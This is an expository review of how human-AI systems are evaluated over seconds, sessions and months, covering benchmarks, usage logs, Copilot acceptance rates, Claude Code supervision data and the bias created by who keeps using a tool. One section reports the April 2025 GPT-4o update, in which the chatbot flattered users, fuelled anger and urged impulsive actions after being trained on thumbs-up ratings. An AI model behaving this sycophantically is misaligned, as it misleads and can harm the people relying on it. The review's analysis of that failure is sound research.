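# Time scales for evaluating human-AI systems: seconds, sessions, and months or years

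## Newell's time scales and the three lengths of evaluation

A human-AI system is an AI model together with the interface through which people use it and the logic that connects the two. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes that logic as the part that turns what a user enters into input for the model. Examples include a chatbot on a phone and a program that suggests the next line of code to a programmer. Evaluating such a system means finding out how well people do with it, and researchers have done this over very different lengths of time. An automatic test of the model or a count of clicks covers seconds, a session in which volunteers try the system lasts minutes or hours, and a small number of studies follow people for days, months or years.

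The division into three lengths goes back to a table in which the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell ordered human actions by how long they take. He worked it out in the 1980s for a theory of the human mind. Researchers later used it to sort studies of AI systems, some of which fit it awkwardly.

### The model's score and the pair's result

Take a doctor who uses a diagnostic assistant. She types in symptoms and test results, the assistant proposes a diagnosis, and she accepts it, looks into it further or replaces it with her own. Suppose, with figures invented for the illustration, that the assistant proposes the right diagnosis in 90 cases out of 100. Patients care about how often the doctor's final diagnosis is right, and that depends on two more numbers: the share of right proposals that she keeps (k), and the share of wrong proposals that she catches and corrects (c). If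 m is the model's own accuracy, then

accuracy of the pair = m × k + (1 − m) × c

A doctor who accepts everything has k = 1 and c = 0, and she is right in 90 cases, the same as the model. A second doctor, who keeps every right proposal and corrects half of the wrong ones, is right in 95. A third, who also corrects half of the wrong ones but rejects 15 per cent of the right ones, is right in only 81.5, well below the model alone. Suppose the manufacturer then improves the model to 94 right proposals in 100. If the better record leads the second doctor to stop checking, her k stays at 1 but her c falls to 0, and the pair gets 94 cases right instead of 95, so patients are slightly worse off even though the model improved by four points.

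Researchers distinguish between the doctor's trust, her reliance and her mental model. Trust is her attitude, the expectation that the assistant will perform well. Reliance is what she does with its output, whether she accepts, checks or overrides it, and k and c both measure reliance. Her mental model is her picture of how the assistant behaves, including when it is likely to be wrong. The three do not always match. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept a proposal she does not much trust, and a doctor who generally trusts the assistant may override it on one rare disease because she has seen it fail there.

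A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers run automatically on a model. It measures m but not k or c. Ma and colleagues therefore separate evaluations of the model from evaluations of the whole system, and they warn that benchmark results and users' preferences do not necessarily track how well users do their tasks. They also distinguish three goals a designer may have, taken from the international standard on usability: effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. For the doctor, these would be correct diagnoses, minutes spent per patient, and whether she likes working with the system. Improving one can worsen another. For instance, fully automatic decisions may save effort, but people may trust them less.

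The values of k and c also depend on the doctor and change over time. On her first morning with the assistant, a doctor cannot know which of its proposals need a second look. After three months she may know, or she may have stopped checking. How good the pair is therefore depends on when we evaluate it, and Newell's table provides terms for describing that time.

### Newell's table

Newell and Stuart Card, a researcher in human-computer interaction, wrote about time scales of human action in a 1985 article, *The prospects for psychological science in human-computer interaction*. The full table appears in Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, where he argued that psychology had accumulated many small theories and should start building single theories of the whole mind. His own candidate was Soar, a computer model of the mind. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell,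 1992) lists what Soar had to account for, including immediate responses, typing, learning skills by practice, solving puzzles and cognitive development. Some of these take less than a second and others take years, so he needed time scales that covered the whole range.

*Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) reproduces the table as follows. Newell uses "system" for whatever operates, or gets done, at a given time scale.

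| Scale (seconds) | Time unit | System | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | months | | Social |
| 10⁶ | weeks | | Social |
| 10⁵ | days | | Social |
| 10⁴ | hours | task | Rational |
| 10³ | 10 minutes | task | Rational |
| 10² | minutes | task | Rational |
| 10¹ | 10 seconds | unit task | Cognitive |
| 10⁰ | 1 second | operations | Cognitive |
| 10⁻¹ | 100 milliseconds | deliberate act | Cognitive |
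| 10⁻² | 10 milliseconds | neural circuit | Biological |
| 10⁻³ | 1 millisecond | neuron | Biological |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 microseconds | organelle | Biological |

Each row is ten times as long as the one below it, and each band is about a thousand times as long as the one below it. The units are approximate, since ten million seconds is a little under four months and a hundred thousand seconds is a little over a day.

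The biological band holds involuntary events such as the firing of a neuron, which takes about a millisecond. Actions begin in the cognitive band. Anderson places key presses and mouse movements among the deliberate acts, which take hundreds of milliseconds. The unit task, at the top of the same band, is a piece of work that a person finishes before turning to the next one, such as correcting a word in a text. Card, Thomas Moran and Newell had observed in 1983 that people tend to split longer jobs into unit tasks, each taking less than a minute. Editing the whole page and working through one patient's case with the diagnostic assistant are both tasks in the rational band. The social band holds changes that need days or longer. Anderson's example is a semester course, which takes a student roughly 100 hours. In the clinic, an example might be the doctor gradually changing which cases she brings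 to the assistant, and her colleagues copying her.

West and Shaeen (2022) explain in *From Neurons to Culture* that the components of each of Newell's levels are made of components from the level below, much as software runs on an operating system that runs on hardware. Newell grouped neighbouring levels into a band when one theoretical language described them best. Neuroscience is used for the biological band and information processing for the cognitive band. The rational band is described in terms of goals and knowledge, because a person does what she believes will get her what she wants.

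Newell thought that the more time people have, the more their behaviour reflects what they know and the less it reveals about the mechanisms that produced it. According to *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a Bowdoin College course note on the relevant chapter, he held that longer time spans put fewer constraints on cognition. In the clinic, this means that the size and position of the "accept" button largely explain how fast the doctor presses it, but explain very little about whether she accepts a proposal after two minutes of thought. To explain that decision, an evaluator has to know what she knows about the patient and the assistant.

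The borders between levels are not sharp. West and Shaeen point out that Newell regarded the whole framework as speculative, and he accepted that events at a lower level can affect a higher one. How much they do so is disputed. Anderson argues that differences of ten milliseconds can affect what a student learns in 100 hours.

Newell's table stops at months, though many human affairs take longer. He speculated about historical and evolutionary bands above the social one but left them out of the table. MacKenzie (2026), in *Looking Back to the Future*, adds the historical group, with rows for years (10⁸ seconds, or about three years), decades and centuries. He studies adaptive systems, meaning programs that adjust themselves in light of past use, and found that this use ranges from less than a second ago to years ago. He prints the decades and centuries in grey because they matter little to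 such programs. Unlike Newell, MacKenzie calls each single row a "band", and he calls Newell's four groups "world views".

### The SPHERE card and its survey

Ma and colleagues brought Newell's scale into the evaluation of human-AI systems. Their SPHERE card is a one-page form that researchers can fill in to plan a study or to document it afterwards. It has five headings: what the researchers evaluate, how they do it, who takes part, when the evaluation takes place (meaning how long it lasts), and how they check that the evaluation is sound. The "when" heading has three options.

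*Immediate* evaluation happens over milliseconds to seconds. Referring to Newell and Card, the authors write that "rational thought processes are not yet at play" in this span. They count automatic benchmarks and telemetry as immediate evaluation. Telemetry is the automatic record of user actions such as clicks, edits and pauses.

*Short-term* evaluation takes minutes or hours and captures what people do and think in a bounded setting. The card's example is AngleKindling, a tool built on the language model GPT-3 that suggests story angles to journalists from a press release. Twelve professional journalists each spent 15 minutes with it and 15 minutes with an older tool, filled in a questionnaire after both, and gave an interview, all within an hour. Ma and colleagues think this is the right length for measuring the benefits of an interaction, but add that the novelty effect, a change in behaviour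 or ratings that fades as a system becomes familiar, can bias the result.

*Long-term* evaluation takes days, months, years or more. It can detect changes in behaviour, effects between people, and shifts in users' mental models, which may not appear in a single session. A long-term study of AngleKindling could have followed how journalists fitted the tool into their working day and whether it changed the kinds of stories they wrote.

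The three lengths of evaluation divide at about the same points as Newell's bands. Seconds correspond to his cognitive band and anything below it, minutes and hours to the rational band, and days or longer to the social band.

To find out what researchers were doing in practice, the team applied the card to 39 systems built on large language models. The systems came from papers published between January 2022 and September 2024, 21 of them at a leading conference on human-computer interaction and 18 at conferences on natural language processing. Six team members first coded the same two papers independently, reaching an agreement of 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed their differences and divided up the remaining papers.

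Thirty of the 39 papers included what the authors call extrinsic evaluation, which tests the system in use rather than its internal quality. These were 20 of the 21 papers from human-computer interaction and 10 of the 18 from language processing. Most often, the evaluation was a controlled comparison on a task that the researchers had set. Only two of the 39 systems were deployed so that researchers could observe people using them in the real world. One was ContextCam, a program for creating images together with an AI, which participants used in their daily lives for three days. The other was a dialogue system that gives instructions in sign language, which members of the public used over more than six months.

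Most of the studies were also small; only five of the 39 had more than 30 participants. Of the 25 that measured effects on users quantitatively, eight reported only the users' own ratings. Running the studies for longer would not have fixed the small samples or the reliance on self-report.

The figure of two in 39 describes a narrow slice of research. Ma and colleagues looked only for papers that introduced a new system, and people who have just built something have an incentive to publish before six months of field use are over. Ma and colleagues note that they left out medical journals and conferences on AI in education, where one might expect to find longer trials. Their search ended in September 2024. The survey is good evidence of how designers tested new language-model systems in the first wave after such models became widely available, but it is a poor guide to how much anybody knows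 about long-term use.

There is slight evidence that filling in the card can prompt researchers to consider longer evaluations. Ma and colleagues asked two lead authors from the surveyed papers how they would improve their evaluations, then had them fill in the card and asked again. After filling it in, both talked about adding a long-term deployment. With only two people and no comparison group, this may just be because the card has a "long-term" box, but the card was partly meant to make people consider that option.

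### Cases that fit badly

Newell sorted things that happen in people by duration, whereas Ma and colleagues sorted studies. The two orderings usually agree, because a study that lasts an hour usually looks at things people do within an hour, but the exceptions are common enough to cause trouble.

Benchmarks are the plainest example. A benchmark run in ten seconds contains no human action, so it has no place on Newell's scale, and rational thought is "not yet at play" only in the trivial sense that no person is taking part. The ten seconds reflect how long the computer takes. If the tasks were harder and the same model needed five hours, the evaluation would count as "short-term" by the clock, but it would reveal nothing more about users. Ma and colleagues' second reason for the label, that a benchmark measures performance at a fixed point in time, is better, but it has nothing to do with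 milliseconds.

Click counts are in the same category for another reason. Each click takes a fraction of a second, and a log can record it as it occurs, but the person clicking may be an hour into a session or a year into using the product. "Immediate" refers to how fine the measurement is, while "short-term" and "long-term" refer to how long the study lasts. A study can be immediate and also short-term or long-term, and the coders marked each length separately, so one system could have all three marks. This keeps the coding consistent, but readers can't tell from an "immediate" mark alone whether the evidence came from new users, experienced users, or no users.

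Developers do not always report how long an evaluation took. One of the example cards describes LearnLM-Tutor, a tutoring system fine-tuned from Google's Gemini 1.0 model. About 60 experts in teaching rated individual turns from tutoring conversations on nine criteria, including whether the turn promoted engagement and whether the tutor monitored the learner's motivation. They rated about 1,500 turns for each of two models, and at least three experts rated each turn. Because the developers did not report how long a rating took, Ma and colleagues coded the exercise as "immediate".

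That is hard to reconcile with their own definition. If an expert needs only three seconds for each of the nine points, rating one turn takes 27 seconds, which is already longer than Newell's unit task and excludes the time spent reading the conversation. Two models with 1,500 turns each and three raters per turn make 9,000 ratings, or 150 for each of the 60 experts. At 27 seconds per rating, each expert has more than an hour's work. More importantly, judging whether a tutor is attending to a pupil's motivation is clearly rational thought. The coding guide describes the three lengths in words but gives no cut-offs in seconds or days, so it didn't help the coders. "Not reported" would have been a more informative entry.

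At the other end of the scale, the SPHERE card puts three days and six months in a single category. Six months is about sixty times as long as three days, a larger ratio than that between a 45-minute session and a one-minute trial. Newell's table also groups days, weeks and months together, in his social band. This did little harm for his purposes, but a user on day three is probably still discovering what a system can do, whereas a user in month six has either made it part of a routine or stopped using it. The SPHERE card would put MacKenzie's row for years in the same category too.

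Even the six months describe only how long the sign-language system was open to the public, so someone who tried it once counts as part of a six-month deployment. The ContextCam participants, who had their program for three days, may well have had more experience with it than that person had with the sign-language system.

### Three quantities under one name

These difficulties have a common source. When people speak of the time scale of an evaluation they may mean any of three quantities.

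The *sampling interval* is the time between one measurement and the next. The *length of exposure* is how long, or how many times, a person has used the system by the time of the measurement. The *delay to outcome* is the time between using the system and when the effect that the researchers care about appears. MacKenzie similarly asks people who build adaptive systems to state separately how far back a system's information goes and how long the events behind that information lasted.

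One number can't describe a study's time scale, because its sampling interval, length of exposure and delay to outcome can differ widely. If a hospital records every keystroke its doctors make in the diagnostic assistant from January to December, the sampling interval is a fraction of a second, which makes the study about as "immediate" as possible. The length of exposure is a year for doctors who were there in January, but only a few weeks for a doctor who joined in December. The delay to outcome depends on what the analyst wants to know. How quickly doctors accept a proposal is visible within seconds, while a tumour that the assistant missed may take years to emerge, and will show up in the patient's records rather than the keystroke logs.

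Each quantity can change while the other two stay fixed. The table starts from the year of logs and changes one quantity at a time. All four studies are hypothetical.

| Study | Sampling interval | Length of exposure | Delay to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes for a year; how fast do doctors accept a proposal? | under a second | up to a year | seconds |
| One timed case a month for a year; same question | a month | up to a year | seconds |
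| Keystrokes in a first session; same question | under a second | under an hour | seconds |
| Keystrokes for a year, linked to patients' records; did missed diagnoses surface later? | under a second | up to a year | months or years |

Under the SPHERE categories, the first and last of these studies would both count as "immediate" for their logs and "long-term" for the year they cover. The first study can end on 31 December, but researchers on the last must keep waiting after all the doctors have logged off.

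The quantities also limit a study in different ways. The sampling interval sets the shortest change that researchers can see. If they measure once a month, they cannot distinguish a habit that a doctor dropped overnight from one that wore off over three weeks. But a shorter interval does not make up for a lack of exposure, because even a million keystrokes from first-time users come from people who do not yet know the system.

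A study that starts with people new to a system must last at least E + D, where E is how long they use the system and D is how much longer researchers expect the effect to take to appear. If the effect of three months of use appears two years later, the study takes at least 27 months, and measuring more often doesn't shorten it. Researchers can shorten the wait by recruiting doctors who have already used the assistant for a year, but the sample will then miss doctors who gave it up during that year, and it may have served those doctors worst.

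## Evaluation in seconds: benchmarks, usage logs and instant ratings

*Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) points out that when developers release a new model, they can report automatic evaluations and quick comparisons between versions, but they do not yet know how the model will affect people's productivity. Some of these quick measurements involve no users, while others record what users click, type or rate.

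### Scores without users

Developers often rank models on a leaderboard by benchmark score, as Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) describe in *Machine Psychometrics*. To build a benchmark for the diagnostic assistant, its developers might collect 1,000 written cases with confirmed diagnoses. A program sends each case to the model, compares the answer with the confirmed diagnosis and counts the matches. If 900 match, the accuracy is 90 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. The program needs no volunteers and can run many cases at once. It can also test next month's model on the same cases, so a clear change in the score must come from the model or its settings.

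Matching an output to a correct answer is easy for a diagnosis and harder for a summary or a piece of software, which can be right in many forms. For code, developers often run tests on the output. For summaries, they may count how many words the output shares with a reference summary.

Most benchmarks give the model a single turn, with the background and task in the prompt. According to Lepine and colleagues, this format is the most common because it makes scores easy to calculate over many tasks. Some developers also query a model many times and take the majority answer, which few customers do. A doctor using the model may forget to mention a symptom, misread the reply or ask a follow-up question, but the score doesn't reflect any of this. Medical benchmarks often reuse exam questions, and exam results are a doubtful guide to practice even for humans. The US medical school admissions test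 predicts later results on multiple-choice exams, but not clinical performance in the first year of residency.

Benchmark tasks can also differ from what people want help with. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, AI programs that edit files and run commands by themselves. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18 per cent of prompts), compared with 12 per cent for writing new code. Most coding benchmarks consist of problems to solve, with complete instructions given at the start.

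When no reference answer exists, developers can use a second model as a judge. They write a rubric, give it to the judge with the user's request and the system's answer, and ask for a score, which they average over many answers. Ma and colleagues mention a dialogue system whose developers used LLaMA-2-70B to rate responses for consistency, relevance, empathy and common sense. Developers can rerun such a judge after every change to the system for a fraction of the cost of human raters. However, a judge may give different scores to the same prompt, and some judges give higher scores to text from particular models.

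For this reason, careful users of model judges compare them with human raters first. Baumann and colleagues wrote rubrics, had human experts label a sample, and tested several models with differently worded prompts before choosing the best combination for each task. One judge rated the success of whole coding sessions from 0 to 100. It gave 87.5 per cent of sessions at least 50, and human annotators gave at least 50 to 88 of the 100 sessions they rated.

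Agreement with human annotators shows that a model judge interprets transcripts much as they do, but a transcript may leave out what matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by whether users had achieved their goals. The researchers checked some of the labels against automatic records, and more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. A stricter measure, "verified success", also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or explicit confirmation from the user.

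Even on this stricter measure, managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to write that they got what they asked for. The researchers could not see whether anyone later used the code.

A simulated user replaces the person during the interaction as well. The developer gives a program a goal and a description of how to behave. The program answers each of the system's outputs with a message or decision until it reaches the goal or a limit on turns. A scoring rule or a judge then grades the result. For example, *Hedwig* (2026) describes tests of the Hedwig system, which adjusts how often a coding agent asks for approval. A "cautious" persona refused every change to configuration, data models or the interfaces between programs, while a "permissive" one approved 95 per cent of requests. After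 the permissive persona's approvals, the system relaxed its checks on low-risk plans.

Such a test can show that the software adapts as its designers intended, but it shows little about how people would respond, because the designers chose the approval rates. Likewise, if we simulate a doctor who keeps every right proposal and catches half of the wrong ones, the pair's accuracy follows from the numbers we put in. The simulated doctor will still catch half of the wrong proposals after a simulated year, even if a real doctor's habits would have changed by then. Ma and colleagues add that models may not adequately imitate people of different backgrounds.

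Developers have started to build simulated users from records of real ones. Two benchmarks from 2026, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, base theirs on the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. This makes the simulated behaviour more realistic, but the records come from early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions with the agents of the time. Developers can only guess how the same people would treat a different agent.

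### From clicks to measures

Telemetry records what real users do and when they do it, and analysts later turn these events into rates. The best-documented early case is GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reported the following averages per user over four weeks, for 2,047 users who had also answered a survey.

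| Event | Average count per user |
|---|---|
| Copilot has an opportunity to suggest something | 13,085 |
| It shows a suggestion | 1,872 |
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 504 |
| The accepted text is unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| The accepted text is unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| The accepted text is mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, here 504 / 1,872, or 27 per cent. The persistence rate is the share of accepted suggestions that survive for a given time. After ten minutes it is 48 per cent if we count only untouched text, and 76 per cent if we also count text that is "mostly unchanged", meaning that single-character insertions, deletions and replacements amount to less than a third of the text. The time to accept is the time between a suggestion appearing and the programmer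 accepting it, if the log records both.

Acceptance rates can differ considerably depending on whether they count suggestions or lines. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites an evaluation at the company ZoomInfo, where more than 400 developers accepted 33 per cent of suggestions but only 20 per cent of suggested lines. If both rates cover the same suggestions, the average accepted suggestion was about 0.6 times as long as the average suggestion shown (0.20 / 0.33) and about half as long as the average rejected one. The developers evidently tended to accept shorter suggestions.

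Accepted suggestions are also hard to interpret. A programmer who accepts one within half a second may have recognised exactly what she was about to type, or may not have read it. She may want to use the text as it stands, use it as a template, or just have it on the screen where she can read it properly. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a programmer with a faulty tab key who accidentally accepts 80 per cent of suggestions and is probably no more productive as a result.

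Mozannar and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to review their own Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing between the logged events, such as checking a suggestion, waiting for one, or putting off thinking about one. A programmer who accepts a suggestion first and checks it later produces the same "accepted" event as one who has already checked it. Labelling separates the two cases, but it takes far longer than counting clicks and relies on people's memory of what they were thinking.

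Coding agents have made the problem more serious, because a click can now permit an action as well as insert text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but the company also takes the figure as a sign that review can become habitual. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. In the clinic example, a log of approvals would show how often the doctor accepts, but separating k from c requires knowing which proposals were right.

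A measure taken a little later can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a company compares two versions of a code assistant, each of which shows 1,000 four-line suggestions (these figures are invented).

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 270 | 360 |
| Acceptance rate | 27% | 36% |
| Lines accepted | 1,080 | 1,440 |
| Accepted lines still present an hour later | 810 | 720 |
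| Share of accepted lines still present | 75% | 50% |

The new version raises acceptance by a third but leaves less code in the file, because programmers now remove or rewrite 720 lines instead of 270. This could happen if the new suggestions look more plausible at first glance but are more often wrong.

If all suggestions are the same length, the share of suggested text that survives is a × s, where a is the acceptance rate and s is the share of accepted text that survives. This falls from 0.27 × 0.75 = 0.20 for the old version to 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.18 for the new one. To match the old version, the new one would have to keep at least 56 per cent of its accepted text. The company can calculate a as soon as programmers respond, but it has to wait an hour to calculate s.

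### Acceptance, survival and productivity

In early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tested whether survival is the better measure of a tool's value. It might be, since a programmer who deletes an accepted suggestion has wasted time on it. They emailed 17,420 people who were using a free preview of Copilot in their everyday work and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged the answers into a perceived productivity score and correlated it with each usage measure.

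Acceptance rate had the highest correlation, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of about zero. This surprised the researchers, but they sensibly proposed that a suggestion a programmer reworks may help her more than an obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. Some of the 720 deleted lines in the invented example may therefore have been useful too.

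A correlation of 0.24 is weak, since it means acceptance accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how productive people said they were. Only about 12 per cent of those invited ended up in the matched data, and survey participants accepted slightly more suggestions than other users. People who like Copilot may both accept more of its suggestions and rate their own productivity more generously. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure how long tasks took, and they cite a small study in which Copilot had no measurable effect on completion times even though participants liked it.

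Acceptance also varied for reasons unrelated to the model. Among users in the United States, it averaged 21.2 per cent during working hours and 23.5 per cent at weekends. Once the researchers accounted for when each person usually programmed, the time itself had little effect, but people accepted fewer suggestions outside their usual hours. A company that tested one version on Tuesday and another on Saturday could therefore see a difference of about two percentage points even if the models were identical.

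GitHub's researchers concluded that acceptance was suitable for coarse monitoring and for comparing small changes to a model, but warned against making it the only target. Splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other would probably turn one acceptance into two without helping anybody. Four years later researchers still had no standard measure, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) found acceptance, efficiency and self-reported productivity all in use.

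Logs of coding agents now track code all the way to the commit, when a developer saves it to the project's permanent history. Baumann and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, or 65 per cent excluding code that an agent itself overwrote before then. Most of the lost code was code that developers decided not to keep.

They then separated the sessions by who had written the committed code. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed code, 65 per cent of the agent's output survived, compared with 56 per cent in sessions where person and agent both contributed. The agent's work may have been better in vibe coding sessions, or people may have looked at it less closely, and the survival figures alone cannot show which.

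A separate check of the code gives some reason to suspect that vibe-coded work gets weaker scrutiny. A scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in joint work and 0.12 in code people wrote alone. People were building different things in these sessions, so this doesn't prove that vibe coding caused the flaws. But a high survival rate does not guarantee that the surviving code is sound, and some flaws may cause trouble only months after the commit.

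The logs also leave out sessions that people abandoned before anything was recorded. The recorded sessions had an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if another 20 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would be 59.

### Instant ratings and the GPT-4o update

Instant ratings at least record what users think. Companies collect them by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, or by showing two answers and asking which the user prefers. In April 2025, these ratings contributed to a well-known failure at OpenAI.

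On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trained its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably strengthened this shift. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have increased sycophancy in some cases.

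Before the release, scores on OpenAI's automatic evaluations were generally good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group and compared their behaviour with that of other users. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company released the new version based on the users' positive signals and later called this "the wrong call".

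By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could clearly see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, improve its automatic evaluations and A/B tests, and offer some updates to volunteers first.

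In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But the short horizon explains only part of the failure, because the problem was visible without months of use. OpenAI recognised it within three days of starting the release, and a benchmark of prompts that encourage a model to endorse a bad plan might have caught it in seconds.

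The company had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then tested it partly on the same kind of rating. The model was therefore likely to score well, and its good ratings were weak evidence that it was better for users. No quick test could have measured how weeks of flattery affect users.

Some ratings come too early simply because the user has not yet acted on the answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when something related happens. For example, if someone gets travel advice and later receives a booking confirmation by email, the extension asks whether they would now rate the advice differently. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them.

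Trust mostly fell between the two ratings. Participants said they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options in the meantime. The study is small, and a p-value of 0.045 for one of six rated qualities is weak evidence of a general pattern. Participants could also give a second rating only when the extension detected a related event, and the advice may not have caused that event. Still, the design rightly accounts for the delay between advice and outcome.

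### Logs kept for months

Usage logs that cover several months can show how behaviour changes with exposure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such a change among Claude Code users. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

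Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) If the researchers had looked only at approvals, they might have concluded that experienced users stop supervising. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a change in strategy, in which beginners check each step in advance and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

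This is plausible, but the log records only interruptions, so it can't show whether an experienced user was watching closely or doing something else in the remaining 91 per cent of turns. Not every interruption is a correction, either. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it.

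Averages can hide such changes when the user base is growing. The median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, while the longest turns (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic expected the median to be stable because new users, who give the agent less freedom, kept joining. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. An average over all users on a given day mixes people in their first session with people in their five-hundredth, so analysts have to sort the records by length of exposure to see the effect of experience.

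Changes to the product can also make a long series of usage data misleading. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default for several of its subscription plans. A graph spanning that change could show users granting the agent more freedom even if none of them had changed their minds about it. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reported that the acceptance rate of Copilot's suggestions rose over several months, with no sign of levelling off after six, and attributed the rise to learning. Better suggestions could produce a similar curve, as could the departure of people who rarely accepted any.

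### Learning, or who stays

The Claude Code results, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged almost five a day, which is exceptionally heavy use. The newcomers with ten sessions include some future heavy users, but also many people who will try the agent for a week and leave. The two groups might have differed from the first day, so experience may not explain the whole difference in how they supervise the agent.

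Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than other users, as judged by Claude. The experienced users may have brought easier tasks, so the researchers compared people within the same narrow type of task, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

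These controls make it unlikely that the choice of tasks explains the whole gap. But they cannot show that people learned, because people doing the same task may have differed in skill from the start. The report lists self-selection and survivorship bias as concerns, because early adopters may be an unusual group and people who gave up on Claude within the year are missing from the data.

Experienced users can outperform newcomers even when no one has improved, because less successful users may be more likely to quit. Suppose 90 people start using a chatbot. Half of them succeed in 60 per cent of their conversations and half in 80 per cent, so the average is 70 per cent. Over six months, 30 people from the weaker half give up, and everyone else continues with the same success rate. The remaining 60 people average (15 × 60 + 45 × 80) / 60, or 75 per cent. If a new group just like the original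 one then joins, the experienced users will be 5 points ahead of the newcomers.

In general, the gap between experienced users and today's newcomers is the sum of three differences:

gap = (stayers now − stayers at their start) + (stayers at their start − everyone who started with them) + (everyone who started with them − today's newcomers)

Any effect of learning appears in the first difference. The second measures the effect of who stayed, and it accounts for all 5 points in the invented example. The third measures how early adopters differ from people who join later. A log from a single week contains the total, but splitting the total into these parts requires records of how people did when they started.

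With such records, analysts can compare each person's first weeks with her later ones, which removes the second and third differences. But the model has usually changed in the meantime, so someone followed from August to February may do better because the newer model is better, whereas users in the February sample could at least choose from the same models in the same week. One remedy is to compare people who started at different times but are using the same model, and then check how successful each group was at the start.

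Even complete logs end when a person leaves, so someone who finished a project looks the same in them as someone who got tired of correcting the agent. More detailed records do not solve this. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled usage often enough to see hourly patterns, but it still had to launch a survey to learn how people thought AI was changing their work outside those sessions.

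## Experiments lasting one session

Usage logs describe people who chose a system and kept using it, so analysts often cannot tell whether the system caused what the logs record. In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets the system and for which tasks. Many experiments last a single session, from a few minutes to a few hours.

### Assigning people, tasks and order

Erhabor, Udayashankar and colleagues tested whether GitHub Copilot helps people write C++ programs that run faster. Each of their 32 participants solved one programming problem with Copilot and another without it.

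In a typical session, researchers recruit people who resemble the intended users, explain the system, and have them do some tasks with it and some without. The researchers measure accuracy and time directly from the tasks. They usually measure workload and satisfaction with questionnaires, such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which participants rate how demanding a task felt.

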